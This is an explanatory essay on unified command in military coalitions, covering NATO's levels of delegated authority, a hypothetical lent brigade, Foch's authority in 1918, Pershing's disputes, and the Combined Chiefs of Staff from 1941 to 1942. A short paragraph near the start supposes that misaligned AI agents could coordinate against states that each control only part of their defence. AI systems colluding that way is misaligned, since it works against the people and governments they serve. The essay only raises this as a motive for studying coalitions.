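# Unified military command in coalitions of sovereign states

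## What a state hands over when it lends its forces to a coalition commander

In a coalition with unified military command, forces from several sovereign states fight under one commander, while each state keeps its own government and army. Each government lends some of its units for some purposes and gives the commander, a foreigner to most of the troops, limited authority over them. The Allies did this in 1918 under the French general Ferdinand Foch, and the British and Americans did it again in the Second World War. NATO, the North Atlantic alliance founded in 1949, has maintained such a command in peacetime.

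The case for unified command is mostly that it saves time. Two allied armies on the same front, each answering to its own capital, have to negotiate everything that affects both, such as which of them covers the ground where they meet, whose reserves move first, and what day an attack begins. An enemy with one commander doesn't have to negotiate these things. If the enemy leaves a gap open for two days and the allies need three to agree on using it, they miss the chance.

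But soldiers die on the orders of whoever commands them. A government answers to its own public for those deaths, and it has reason to fear that a foreign general will sacrifice its troops to protect another country's capital. Strong states have this fear too. In peacekeeping, the United States limits a foreign commander of its troops to organizing, coordinating and directing their mission tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping* (2001). It also seeks a clear written definition of the mission and takes an active part in the political bodies that oversee it. Some members of Congress wanted tighter limits. They objected that ceding even some control to a foreigner might impinge on US sovereignty, the Congressional Research Service reported, although other countries' troops had served under American commanders. In 1995 the House of Representatives passed a bill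 to restrict placing US troops under United Nations command, but the Senate did not pass it. President Clinton vetoed a defence bill partly because it contained a similar restriction.

Some writers on AI risk have turned to military coalitions because misaligned AI agents (systems pursuing aims their developers and users did not intend) might act together against states that each control only part of the defence. Those states could then lose time, as separate armies do. Coalitions offer a long record of states trying to avoid such delays while keeping their sovereignty.

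### One commander or one aim

Unity of command means that all the forces in an operation answer to one commander with authority to direct them. Unity of effort requires only that the forces work towards the same aim, whether or not they share a commander. *AJP-01*, NATO's highest-level doctrine publication, treats unity of effort as the goal and unity of command as the main way for military forces to achieve it.

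NATO itself often settles for unity of effort. Prescott (2022), in *Understanding Supported/Supporting Interrelationships*, describes how this works between headquarters of equal standing. If the aim is to keep sea routes open across Europe, for example, the alliance's maritime command leads as the "supported" command, and a task force in the south helps as a "supporting" one. The maritime command states what it needs and when, and the task force decides how to use its own units to provide it. Neither can give the other orders. Prescott recommends this arrangement when geography or scarce resources rule out a single task force with everything it needs, and advises against it when one commander already has the forces and the authority.

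This relationship works inside NATO because a commander stands above both parties. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's senior operational commander, usually sets it up. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), the current edition, requires the commander who sets up the relationship to resolve any conflict of interest within it. Sovereign governments have no such superior, so when they disagree about the common aim, unity of effort lasts only as long as they are willing to bargain.

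Under NATO's definition, an alliance rests on a formal agreement between two or more nations for broad, long-term objectives. A coalition is usually looser, a group of states that come together for a particular war or operation and may part when it ends. An alliance can still go for years without a common commander, while a coalition formed in a few weeks can have one.

### The levels of authority

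Full command is a state's complete authority over its own forces. It covers administration as well as operations, and it exists only within a national service, so no NATO or coalition commander has it. According to the White House text of Presidential Decision Directive 25, the US policy of May 1994 on multilateral peace operations, the president "will not relinquish command authority over U.S. forces" but will consider, case by case, placing some of them under the operational control of a competent UN commander. A 2015 White House memorandum left the directive in effect wherever the two did not conflict.

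The authority a state hands over comes in grades. Operational command (OPCOM) is delegated authority to assign missions, deploy and reassign units, and delegate control further. Operational control (OPCON) is narrower and lets the commander direct the forces in specified missions, usually within limits of function, time or place. Tactical command (TACOM) lets a commander set tasks, but only to carry out a mission assigned by a higher authority. Tactical control (TACON) is the detailed and usually local direction of movements. The table combines these definitions with the fuller notes in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2019), which the 2025 text replaced.

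| Level | Assign missions | Split units | Move units | Discipline troops | Supply troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full command (the state only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OPCOM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless the state grants it separately |
| OPCON | Yes, within limits of function, time or place | No, unless the state agrees | Yes, within the same limits | No | No, unless the state grants it separately |
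| TACOM | Only tasks within a mission already set | No | As the task requires | No | No |
| TACON | No | No | Locally, for tasks already set | No | No |

Governments and commanders argue mostly about the line between OPCOM and OPCON. A commander with OPCOM can split a formation and give its parts separate missions, while one with OPCON has to keep it whole. NATO gives practical reasons for keeping a contingent together: its parts often depend on each other to function, and a battalion separated from its parent brigade may lose its supply of fuel and spare parts. National pride may also play a part.

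OPCOM also gives a commander wider use of forces than OPCON. In the 2019 edition, NATO allowed a commander to use forces under OPCOM for any purpose. Under the 2025 wording, a commander with OPCOM can use them throughout the assigned area of operations, while OPCON limits their use to the strategic plan approved by the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing political body, which decides by consensus. SACEUR traditionally receives OPCOM, as Prescott notes, and can then pass OPCON of particular forces to subordinate commanders.

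Operational control (OPCON) has a wider meaning within the American forces than in NATO. In *Joint Staff Organization*, a US military training text, it usually includes full authority to organize commands and forces, which the NATO version leaves out. An American officer and an ally can therefore both say "operational control" and mean different powers.

### How the authority changes hands

Transfer of authority is the formal act by which a state places named forces under a coalition commander at a stated level of authority. In NATO, it happens after an operation plan has been approved, the Council has issued an execution directive, and SACEUR's command has sent out an activation order. Each state then hands over the forces it has declared, either in an assembly area or where they embark. The state controls them until this handover. NATO asks its members to make the transfer as early as they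 can so that the deployment stays coordinated. It also warns its planners that assigned reinforcements may need further approval before they deploy, even after the alliance has approved the operation, so planners allow for the delay in the timetable.

In military doctrine, a state *transfers* authority from its national chain of command to the allied one, while a commander *delegates* authority to subordinates within a single chain. Commanders cannot delegate more authority than they received, so the limits a government sets when it transfers authority bind every allied officer further down. A commander who has delegated authority can later change its conditions or take it back.

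### A brigade on loan

A hypothetical case illustrates the limits. A state called Norland joins a coalition and transfers one brigade, made up of three infantry battalions, an artillery battalion and their supply units. Norland's letter of transfer places the brigade under the coalition commander's OPCON for the defence of the eastern region, from 1 March to 31 August. Norland remains responsible for supply, and a Norland brigadier leads the brigade. During the summer, the coalition commander considers five orders.

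1. *Move to the river in the eastern region and hold its two bridges.* She may give this order. It is a mission of the agreed kind, in the agreed place and period, and OPCON includes the power to deploy the brigade for it.

2. *Send one infantry battalion to another country's division, which is short of troops.* She may not, because this would employ a part of the brigade separately. She can ask Norland to agree, and Norland might well say yes, but it would be a request.

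3. *Fight for the next two weeks, as a whole brigade, under the commander of that division.* This she may order. OPCON allows her to assign tactical command or tactical control of the brigade to somebody else. Norland's soldiers can therefore end up taking orders from a general whom Norland's government never chose, with nobody having broken the terms of the letter.

4. *Cross into the southern region, where the enemy has broken through.* She may not. The limit of place was probably easy to write in February, and it is in a crisis like this that it costs the most, since she has to wait for an answer from Norland's capital while the enemy keeps moving.

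5. *Arrest the brigadier, who refused to hold the bridges, and put him on trial.* She may not do this either, although her order about the bridges was a proper one and his refusal was not. Discipline stays with Norland. She can report him and ask for a replacement.

If Norland had granted OPCOM and set no geographic limit within the coalition's area of operations, the coalition commander could have sent the battalion away and moved the brigade south. She still could not have punished the brigadier, because no level of delegated authority includes that power. When an officer from another country refuses an order, every coalition commander depends on that officer's government to enforce it.

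### Four questions to ask of any shared command

Real arrangements have often been vaguer than Norland's letter, or have changed in the middle of a campaign. Comparing them requires asking, for each one, what the states delegated, what they kept, who settled disputes, and how a state could withdraw the authority it had given.

A commander's title is a poor guide to how much authority states have delegated. A commander with a grand title may hold only what NATO calls coordinating authority, which is the right to make the parties consult each other but not to make them agree. If discussion fails, the commander can only refer the matter to someone else. A better guide is which of the powers in the table the commander holds, above all the power to split units and to move them out of the area for which their government sent them.

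States keep more than the term "full command" suggests. They retain discipline and administration, and they can limit the commander's influence over supply, maintenance, transport and some medical care. A state may grant a NATO commander some control over its logistic units, but NATO requires the letter of transfer to specify this, and the grant excludes stocks held by the state's own support units unless the state has also agreed to include them. The contributing state has the final say on when its troops rotate home. It can also attach national caveats, which are restrictions on how the commander may use its forces. These caused NATO considerable trouble in its operations after 1993. A national chain of command often runs alongside the allied one, so a brigadier may hear from two headquarters at once.

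Disputes between commanders go up the chain of command until they reach someone with authority over both sides. In NATO, for example, SACEUR decides which of two competing operations has priority. A dispute between the commander and a government cannot be settled this way, because the chain has no level above a sovereign state. NATO's 2019 doctrine allows irreconcilable differences to be referred to the strategic level, but a ruling there cannot bind a government that has kept full command, so the dispute has to be negotiated. Coalitions have sometimes prepared for this by giving each national commander a right of appeal, which lets him refer a coalition order to his own government before carrying it out. These appeals cause the kind of delay that a single commander was meant to prevent.

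Norland can withdraw its brigade most simply by letting the coalition commander's authority expire. That authority ends on 1 September, whatever the brigade is doing, unless Norland has renewed it. A more orderly way is to transfer authority back when the operation ends. In NATO, SACEUR keeps OPCOM, where states granted it, until authority returns to each contributor. Norland can also recall the brigade in the middle of a campaign. Because Norland never gave up full command, its government can order the brigade home at any time, and the brigadier would have to obey. The government might hesitate, however, because a brigade that is holding two bridges cannot leave without opening a gap in the line, with allied troops on either side.

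## 1914 to 1918: from separate armies to Foch as Allied commander

For most of the First World War, nobody had authority over all the Allied armies in France. Each army took its orders from its own capital, neighbouring headquarters exchanged liaison officers, and the commanders held occasional conferences. Agnew, in *Coalition Warfare* (1971), found that the Allies had no shared planning agency, no formal system for exchanging intelligence and no coordination of supply.

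### Cooperation by agreement

The governments could think this was enough because it sometimes worked, and because it spared every general from obeying a foreigner. According to *The Memoirs of Marshal Foch*, British and French armies attacked together on the Somme in September 1916 on a front of nearly twenty miles, took three successive German positions and advanced more than three miles. Foch commanded the French armies there and had reason to praise the result. But he also writes that in August the French had urged Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, to resume attacking on a wide front without delay. Haig agreed in principle but wanted some local gains first, and since the French were there to support him, they had to wait.

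A plan made at a conference was also easy to drop. At an inter-Allied meeting at Chantilly in November 1916, the French commander-in-chief presented a plan for British and French attacks that were to be ready by 1 February. A month later General Robert Nivelle took over the French armies and adopted a different plan.

Nivelle wanted to break through towards Laon, while Haig preferred an offensive of his own in Flanders. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had little faith in Haig and took Nivelle's side. He got the War Cabinet to approve French command of the British army without telling Haig or Sir William Robertson, the chief of the Imperial General Staff. The two generals learned of it on 26 February 1917, at a conference in Calais supposedly about railways. The next day they threatened to resign. The compromise put Haig under Nivelle's direction for the coming offensive only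 and left him free to choose his methods within his own sector. He could also depart from an instruction he thought would endanger his army, provided he reported his reasons to London.

Nivelle's offensive failed in the spring, and part of the French army mutinied. British generals had come to suspect that talk of unified command was a plot by their own prime minister, which made it hard for Lloyd George to propose it again. The British government had granted the French command one day and weakened it the next. Agnew blames the lack of a supreme headquarters that could have compared the two generals' plans and backed one of them, or neither. This argument has some merit, since Nivelle commanded one of the armies whose claims he was supposed to weigh. But Agnew can't show that a supreme headquarters would have chosen better. Nivelle's plan might have won it over, as it had a prime minister.

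### The Supreme War Council and the missing reserve

In July 1917 Foch, by then chief of the French General Staff, asked the Allied governments for a permanent inter-Allied military body to prepare the rapid movement of troops between fronts. He feared that Russia would leave the war and free German divisions for the west. Foch recalled Lloyd George answering that a Russian defection was not very probable and that military men lacked imagination. On 24 October, German and Austrian troops broke the Italian line at Caporetto.

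Two weeks later, at Rapallo in Italy, the British, French and Italian governments created the Supreme War Council. The founding text is in the Department of the Army's *United States Army in the World War, 1917-1919* (1948). Each power would send its prime minister and one other minister at least once a month, normally to Versailles, and keep a military representative there as an adviser. The Council would examine the national war plans and propose changes, but it could only make recommendations to the governments. The general staffs and field commanders remained responsible to their own governments.

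General Tasker Bliss, the American military representative on the Supreme War Council, complained that it provided political control when the armies needed military control. He later conceded that the Council had made each head of government consider the others' interests as well as his own. The Allies also used the Council in 1918 to prepare for a decisive campaign in 1919. McCrae (2014) studies this planning in *'Ambushed by Victory'*.

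The Council came closest to commanding troops on 2 February 1918, when it decided to create a general reserve. It gave control of the reserve to an executive committee under Foch, which could fix the number of divisions, choose where to station them and order them to move. Until the committee ordered a move, national commanders remained responsible for the divisions' discipline, training and administration. Once the divisions moved, they would come under the commander they were sent to help. Any military representative who could not accept a decision could appeal to the Council.

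On 6 February the committee asked for about 30 divisions, a seventh of the British, French and Italian total. It wanted 13 or 14 from the French, 9 or 10 from the British and 7 from the Italians, and described this as a minimum.

The commanders thought they had nothing to spare. Haig had just told the Council that heavy fighting could reduce his army from 57 divisions to about 35 by the end of October, even with American units helping to fill the gaps. Philippe Pétain, who had replaced Nivelle, expected to lose 25 divisions to ordinary wastage between April and October, which would leave him about 75. The two men had also privately agreed to send each other troops if either was in trouble. Haig relied on this agreement and declined to give up his share of the reserve. The committee had full power over divisions already in the reserve but could not put any there itself. When the Germans attacked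 on 21 March, the reserves "were not found available", as General John J. Pershing, the American commander, wrote in his final report, reproduced by USGenNet.

It is still hard to judge how well the private arrangement worked. In newspaper correspondence from 1929, kept in Bean's *Diaries, AWM38 3DRL 606/251/1*, one writer accused Pétain of failing to counter-attack with six promised divisions between 21 and 26 March. A French critic had replied that 42 French divisions came to help the British between 21 March and 3 April. Both claims could be right, because the critic's count includes the first week after Foch's appointment.

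### Doullens and Beauvais

By 26 March the German advance threatened to separate the British army from the French. According to a newspaper summary in Papers Past's *War History*, Bliss later wrote that only the menace of "irretrievable disaster" overcame the Allies' reluctance, and that they chose Foch despite Haig's unwillingness. The writer who accused Pétain in 1929 instead credited Haig with demanding a supreme commander. Haig had probably changed his mind. He had resisted a common reserve in February, when he trusted Pétain's promise, but a month later he needed someone who could make Pétain send more troops.

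The British and French governments reached their first agreement that day at Doullens, near the front. Eight days later, at Beauvais, they replaced it with a stronger one, which the Americans also signed. The table compares the two.

| Subject | Doullens, 26 March 1918 | Beauvais, 3 April 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | British and French | British, French and American |
| Foch's task | Coordinate the Allied armies on the western front | Coordinate those armies and direct strategy |
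| Foch's powers | None stated; he is to reach agreement with the commanders-in-chief | All the powers needed to make coordination effective |
| Tactical direction | Not mentioned | Kept by each national commander "to the fullest extent" |
| Right of appeal | Not mentioned | To a commander's own government, if he thinks Foch's instructions endanger his army |

At Doullens the governments also invited the commanders-in-chief to give Foch the information he needed. His authority was roughly what NATO would now call coordinating authority, with no power to overrule Haig or Pétain. Popular accounts often greatly overstate it. History of War's *26 March 1918*, for instance, states that he received "overall command" that day. An account in Bean's *Diaries* puts the Belgian, American and Italian troops on the western front under his control as well, though none of their governments had taken part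 in the agreement.

The French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, thought the Doullens wording too weak and asked for the meeting at Beauvais. The most important phrase there was "the strategic direction of military operations", which meant that Foch could decide where the armies should attack or defend, and with what share of their combined strength. Each army's commander then decided how it fought. Nobody defined where strategy ended and tactics began, so the boundary had to be settled case by case.

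A commander could use the appeal clause only if he judged that his army was in danger, not merely because he thought Foch's plan was poor. But he alone made that judgement, and the governments did not specify whether he had to carry out the order while he waited for an answer. The US Army chief George Marshall drew on the precedent of 1918 when he argued for a single theatre commander in 1941, and the arrangements of 1942 again included a right of appeal.

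On 14 April Foch received the title of commander-in-chief of the Allied armies in France, but this did not change the division of powers agreed at Beauvais. The governments understood well how the Beauvais agreement differed from the Doullens one. At the Council's meeting of 1 and 2 May, the Italian prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, discussed whether Foch's authority should extend to Italy. Lloyd George reminded the meeting that the appeal clause was "a very important reservation", as the American diplomat Frazier reported in *File No. 763.72Su/86*. Orlando accepted the Beauvais terms for Italian troops fighting in France, but only Doullens-style coordination for the army in Italy. He added that he would favour a supreme commander in Italy too if British, French and American armies were ever fighting there beside his own.

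### How Foch commanded

Foch worked with a small French staff under General Maxime Weygand, and the Allies attached missions to it. The staff was not integrated and could not have run three armies in detail. It also had no control over British and American supply, so Foch could move an army only as far as its own supply system allowed. In August 1918 he asked for one of his officers to take charge of the whole Allied rear.

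Foch therefore relied heavily on getting commanders to agree. On 24 July he called them together at his headquarters at Bombon, and each proposed what his own army should do. Pershing recorded that these proposals became the basis for the Allied operations that followed. Foch was still consulting the commanders in October, when he asked each of them at Senlis what armistice terms he would demand, according to Pershing's memoir in Utah Digital Newspapers. Haig had given his view before Pétain and Pershing spoke, so Foch asked him whether he wanted to change it. Haig did not, and Foch asked them all to put their terms in writing.

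Foch's authority was stronger over reserves, which he could move even when this weakened one of the national armies. To meet the March offensive, the French took over about 60 kilometres of front between the Oise and Amiens, and they sent more help to the British during the German attack on the Lys in April. When the Germans struck the French on the Aisne at the end of May and drove towards the Marne, Foch began to move troops from the British zone to support the French. These included five American divisions, which left after a consultation with Haig on 3 June. Haig protested to London because a large German reserve still faced him in the north. British and French ministers and generals met in Paris on 7 June and left Foch in control of the reserves.

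In July Foch also asked for four British divisions to help meet an attack he expected in Champagne. Haig thought the next attack would fall on his own front. The War Cabinet left him to decide whether to appeal under the Beauvais clause, which made him responsible if he refused the divisions and the French line broke, or if he sent them and the British line broke. He sent all four and did not appeal.

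Foch did not always get his way with Haig. In mid-August he pressed Haig to continue an attack near Roye, where German resistance had stiffened. Haig refused, saying that he answered to his own government for the use of British troops. Foch gave in and accepted a British attack farther north. Strictly, the choice of where to attack was strategic and belonged to Foch. But he could hardly have enforced it, because only Haig's government could discipline Haig, and a second attack elsewhere was better for Foch than a public quarrel.

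### Pershing and the American army

Pershing's dispute with the Allies began long before Foch's appointment. His instructions called for a "separate and distinct" American force, which he took to mean an army with its own sector of the front. The British and French wanted to use American infantry to fill their own divisions, a policy known as amalgamation.

The British and French had a good military argument for putting American troops in their own divisions. Haig told the Supreme War Council in January 1918 that new British divisions had needed nine months' training at home and another six in France before they were fit for hard fighting. By that estimate, an independent American army would be of little help in 1918. Pétain proposed bringing the infantry over first and placing it by battalions or regiments in French and British divisions, and he promised that the Americans could have their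 units back later. Bliss replied that American troops already training with the Allies would fight wherever they were when an attack came, but that permanent amalgamation "would be intolerable to American sentiment".

Pershing doubted that he could reassemble an American army once its infantry had served under foreign command. Lonergan (1929) argues in *It Might Have Been Lost!* that the infantry would have gained experience while the American staffs and artillery went stale, and that nobody could then have rebuilt proper divisions from such unevenly trained parts. Lonergan firmly supports Pershing, but he prints British cabinet papers that show the pressure from both sides. President Wilson had told the British ambassador that he agreed "in principle" to amalgamation and had left the details to his generals. London understood him to have promised 480,000 men over four months. Pershing recognized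 an obligation to lend only 60,000, in April, and one British general left a meeting with him convinced that he cared more about making an American army than about helping the British that summer.

There was also a political motive. *The U.S. Army in World War I, 1917–1918* points out that an American part in the decisive theatre would give Wilson more say over the peace. He would presumably have had less say if American battalions had been scattered through French and British divisions.

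The Beauvais agreement did not give Foch the power to break up Pershing's divisions, so he had to bargain for infantry like everyone else. In one conversation, according to Pershing's account in Utah Digital Newspapers, Foch asked for three months of infantry shipments, with the other arms to follow. Pershing calculated that this would delay his artillery until October or November and an American army until the next spring. Foch found this rather pessimistic and thought the other troops could start crossing in August. Although Foch was supposed to direct Pershing, the two later signed a compromise with Lord Milner, by then the British war minister, that gave combat troops priority in the summer's shipping. The text, in Pershing's report on USGenNet, describes the shipment of undertrained men as "a temporary and exceptional departure" from sound practice.

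Pershing was much more flexible in an emergency. During the first German offensive he offered Foch all his combat troops, even though this meant scattering them along the Allied front. Two months later American divisions were fighting under French direction at Cantigny and near Château-Thierry. By August he considered the emergency over and wanted them back. On 9 August Foch agreed that Pershing could form an American army, which would attack the German salient at St. Mihiel.

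On 30 August Foch proposed a different plan. British and French successes had convinced him that the Allies could do much more before winter, and he wanted the Americans in the main attack farther west. According to Pershing's report on USGenNet, Foch would keep 10 or 11 American divisions for St. Mihiel, put 4 to 6 under the French Second Army between the Meuse and the Argonne forest, and leave 8 to 10 for an American army on the Aisne. The attacks would begin on 10, 15 and 20 September.

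Pershing refused. The Marshall Foundation's *St. Mihiel and the Meuse Argonne* (2014) describes a stormy meeting in which Foch asked him whether he wanted a part in the coming battle. He did, but only with an American army. According to a 1929 newspaper account, Papers Past's *World War Echo*, he told Foch to give him a sector anywhere Foch liked. If he did say this, he was keeping close to the Beauvais terms by letting Foch choose the battlefield but not divide the army that fought on it. The dispute was over the distinction NATO now makes between OPCOM and OPCON.

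Foch and Pershing settled within days, and each got what he cared about most. Pershing kept his army together and took on the whole attack between the Meuse and the Argonne. Foch secured agreement that this attack would start by 25 September and that a much smaller operation at St. Mihiel would come first. The resulting timetable was very demanding. According to Pershing's report on USGenNet, two corps headquarters, almost all the army's artillery and aircraft, and three divisions had to be on their way to the next battlefield by the fourth day at St. Mihiel. Two of those divisions were also to play a leading part in the St. Mihiel attack.

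Even then, the American army depended on the French for much of its artillery and aviation. Pétain also placed the French troops taking part at St. Mihiel under Pershing's personal command, so the two armies were now lending forces to each other.

### Did unified command win the war?

Agnew credits the unified coalition with halting the German spring offensive and bringing about victory in the autumn. He suggests that the same approach a year earlier might have cut total casualties by 25 per cent, but he gives no calculation for that figure. He also seems to overstate the effect in the spring. Pershing, although he favoured a supreme commander, credited the prompt cooperation of the British and French headquarters with stemming the first attack. That attack was almost spent when the governments met at Beauvais, so Foch's powers can have made a real difference only to the later offensives,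 when he decided how to share out shrinking reserves.

There is a strong case that troop numbers explain the Allied victory. Haig and Pétain had both forecast in January that their armies would shrink through 1918, and no change of command could have reversed that, but American troops could. The Americans had about 300,000 men in France on 21 March and 600,000 by the end of May, though many were still in training. Germany had lost hundreds of thousands of men in its offensives and could not replace them. It would have been in serious trouble by the autumn even against badly coordinated opponents. But American numbers do not explain everything, because the British and French still did most of the fighting. Smith's *US Effects on Allied Strategic Decision Making During the First World War* describes the United States as playing a supporting role.

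According to H-Soz-Kult's summary, Elizabeth Greenhalgh thinks the partnership between Britain and France contributed a good deal to the victory, but that the two allies learned to run it properly only after nearly four years of war and two serious crises. This seems the most reasonable view. American manpower and German losses meant that Germany would lose if the Allies were still fighting by the autumn. Foch helped keep them fighting in the early summer by moving troops that Haig and Pétain would each have preferred to keep. In September he got the Allies to attack along most of the front in quick succession, which gave the Germans little rest. He probably shortened the war, but it is much harder to show that the Allies would have lost without him.

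## 1941 to 1943: the Combined Chiefs of Staff and the first Allied theatre commands

Two weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Winston Churchill and his military chiefs came to Washington to plan the war with President Roosevelt. The conference, code-named Arcadia, ran from 22 December 1941 to 14 January 1942. The British had been at war for more than two years and arrived with prepared papers and an agreed position. The Americans were much less organized, but the US Army chief, George Marshall, a former aide to Pershing, was determined that the Allies should not take years to appoint a single commander, as they had in the First World War.

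### Marshall's case and Churchill's objection

A quarrel over reinforcements gave Marshall an opportunity to argue for a single Allied commander. According to *Arcadia*, a chapter in Forrest Pogue's biography of Marshall, Roosevelt met Churchill on Christmas Eve without his military chiefs. He agreed to discuss giving the British the reinforcements meant for General Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines if they could not reach MacArthur. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, let it be known that he would resign if Roosevelt kept making decisions this way, and Roosevelt denied having agreed to anything. Marshall concluded that the Allies would keep having the same argument until one person was responsible for the whole region.

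On Christmas Day Marshall proposed that one officer should command all the air, ground and naval forces in each theatre, or major region of the war. He argued that cooperation would not be enough because no local commander could see the whole situation and no service would willingly put its units under another. Air Chief Marshal Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, disagreed. The minutes in the Joint History Office's *The Arcadia Conference* record his view that everything moved smoothly once the highest authority had allocated the forces and issued a directive. Marshall replied that the two countries already agreed about allocation, and that he was talking about operations in the field.

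Marshall had surprised the meeting and got no decision. He then had Dwight Eisenhower, then a brigadier general on the War Department's planning staff, draft instructions for a supreme commander, with safeguards for each country's interests. When the chiefs discussed the draft on 27 December, the British unexpectedly complained that it gave the commander too little power. Field Marshal Sir John Dill, whom Churchill had just replaced as head of the British Army, thought the restrictions would make it very difficult to exercise command. Marshall agreed that they were severe but said, according to the State Department's *United States Minutes*, that even a commander who could only tell Washington what he wanted would be an improvement. Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Fleet, doubted that the governments would accept a supreme commander without the restrictions.

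Churchill objected, telling Roosevelt that Foch had handled troops on one front from the Channel to the Vosges, whereas the forces in the Pacific were widely scattered. He preferred a separate commander for each service, reporting to a supreme council in Washington. On the morning of 28 December, Marshall went to Churchill's bedroom at the White House to argue with him. When Churchill asked what an army officer could know about handling a ship, Marshall asked what a naval officer knew about handling a tank.

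Churchill gave way the same day, subject to his cabinet's approval. Marshall made this easier by offering the command to a British general, Sir Archibald Wavell, who was unlikely to strip Singapore of troops. Sir Alan Brooke, the new head of the British Army, called the plan "wild and half-baked". Dill accepted the principle but disliked making a British officer responsible for disasters about to hit both countries.

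Churchill was right about the distances, and Marshall later admitted that one man could not possibly control such an area very well. But nobody was in command there, and the chiefs kept having to interrupt a conference on world strategy to decide whether cargoes should go to Manila, Singapore or Australia. Under Churchill's council, they would still have had to make those decisions.

### Who would give the commander his orders

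In a cable to the Australian government, *Mr R G Casey Minister to the United States*, Casey summarized a draft under which the supreme commander would answer to his own government and communicate only through it. With Wavell in the post, American, Dutch and Australian forces would have served under a general who took his orders from London. On 29 December King instead proposed a council with one member each for the Americans, the British and the Dutch, and a fourth shared by Australia and New Zealand. The council would send its recommendations to Roosevelt and to a deputy whom Churchill would appoint in Washington.

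The British chiefs proposed using the existing American and British staffs rather than creating a new body. Their memorandum, published by the State Department as *Proposed Method of Handling Matters Concerning the Southwest Pacific Theater*, warned that a new body's Dutch, Australian and New Zealand members would probably want to consult their governments before giving an opinion. King and Marshall agreed to the proposal. According to the minutes, also published by the State Department, the chiefs added a stronger reason the next day, that only they could weigh the needs of this theatre against those of all the others.

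This settled how one theatre would be directed. For the rest of the war, the British offered to leave a Joint Staff Mission in Washington to represent their chiefs. They wanted Dill to head it as Churchill's representative, above the service chiefs. Marshall told them that if he could accept anyone in such a position, he would accept Dill, but that nobody should stand between the chiefs and the two heads of government. Dill, embarrassed, asked them to drop the idea. The conference then created the Combined Chiefs of Staff (CCS) without debate.

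### How the Combined Chiefs worked

From mid-1942 the American members were Marshall for the army, King for the navy, General Henry Arnold for the army's air forces, and Admiral William Leahy, who presided over the Americans' own meetings and told them what Roosevelt thought. Arnold was Marshall's subordinate but joined as an equal because the British had an independent air force and Portal needed a counterpart. The British members were Brooke, Portal and the head of the Royal Navy, first Sir Dudley Pound and later Sir Andrew Cunningham. They came in person only to the major conferences, such as Casablanca and Quebec. At other meetings, officers of the Joint Staff Mission took their places, and Dill sat with them on Churchill's behalf.

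The Combined Chiefs of Staff first met on 23 January 1942, according to the minutes in their *Post Arcadia* (1942). The National WWII Museum's *First Washington Conference* gives the date as 9 February, probably a confusion with the first meeting of the American chiefs on their own. A British brigadier and two naval commanders, one British and one American, formed the secretariat. The members were to meet weekly in Washington, and their committees worked in the same building, according to the Marshall Foundation's *The Combined Chiefs of Staff* (2024).

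Planners from both countries prepared the papers, and the chiefs approved them, amended them or sent them back. At Arcadia, Portal and Arnold both objected to the number of aircraft in a plan for landing in North Africa, and the chiefs returned it to the planners. Even with joint secretaries, the two sides could leave a meeting with different ideas of what they had decided. On 26 December the British thought the chiefs had accepted a paper on priorities in the Atlantic, while the Americans thought they had accepted it only in principle, and the next day Pound asked why he was looking at a new draft.

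The Combined Chiefs did not vote. Each country's chiefs settled on a position among themselves, and a decision required both sides to agree, so neither could outvote the other. They also needed political approval. The procedure they laid down for Wavell's theatre, attached to the *Directive to the Supreme Commander, ABDA Area, 3 January 1942* (1942), had five steps:

1. The supreme commander, or one of the governments, sent a proposal to the chiefs of staff in both London and Washington.
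2. The chiefs in London immediately told their representatives in Washington whether they would be sending an opinion.
3. The American chiefs and the British representatives agreed on a recommendation, which they gave to Roosevelt and telegraphed to Churchill.
4. Churchill told Roosevelt whether he agreed with it.
5. Washington sent the order to the supreme commander in both leaders' names.

In later commands, orders usually went through the chiefs of the country that had supplied the commander. Eisenhower received his orders from Marshall and replied through him, according to *The Coalition Command*, a chapter in Pogue's official history. This allowed Marshall to constantly remind Eisenhower of the American view, although Eisenhower was supposed to serve both countries.

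The Combined Chiefs had much more power than the Supreme War Council of 1917, which could only make recommendations to governments. But Roosevelt and Churchill could overrule their own chiefs, and nobody could overrule either leader if they disagreed. At Arcadia, Marshall warned that a failed first operation would badly damage American morale. Roosevelt cared more about getting American troops into action across the Atlantic soon. Churchill later used this difference to persuade Roosevelt to invade North Africa in the autumn of 1942.

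### Dill and Marshall

Dill and Marshall did much of the bargaining before the formal meetings. The British chiefs cabled their views to Dill, who often discussed them privately with Marshall. Marshall later recalled that Dill would read him a message without mentioning that Churchill wanted his reaction. Marshall would swear, and Dill would write it down. Dill then admitted that Churchill had asked, showed Marshall the notes, and helped him strengthen the language. London thus learned that Marshall was furious without his reaction going through the regular channels. Dill also softened some of the messages from London and explained why his colleagues there insisted on certain points.

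Each side sometimes suspected Dill. Some Americans believed he was leading Marshall into British traps, while Marshall feared that London thought Dill too American. Marshall was convinced that only his own efforts had saved Dill's job in the last year of Dill's life. No agreement between the two governments could have guaranteed that the two men would like each other, and Dill had come to Washington partly by accident. Churchill was about to send him to Bombay as a governor when Japan attacked, and may have given him the American post mainly to soften his dismissal.

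*Arcadia* gives this friendship as the main reason the Combined Chiefs worked so well. Pogue also mentions a common language, a common purpose and the two countries' roughly equal contributions early in the war. Towards the end, when the Americans supplied far more men and weapons, the British had little choice but to follow American strategy. Both countries still had to agree, but a British refusal carried much less weight.

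### Munitions and shipping

Pershing had taught Marshall that a commander needs control of his supplies. In January 1942 the British proposed that a combined committee in Washington allocate munitions in bulk to Britain and a group of countries under its care, including the Dominions, France and Turkey. A British committee would then share them out. The Americans suspected that Britain wanted to use American weapons for its own ends. After some argument, the chiefs agreed that finished weapons should go where strategy required them. Committees in Washington and London would make the allocations under the direction of the Combined Chiefs.

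Roosevelt and Churchill were considering a different plan, in which civilian-led boards would answer directly to them. Marshall believed such boards could wreck an agreed operation by refusing to equip it. Just before the last session, Roosevelt showed Marshall a draft order, and Marshall said he could not remain responsible for his office on those terms. Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins, who was to lead the Washington board, unexpectedly took Marshall's side.

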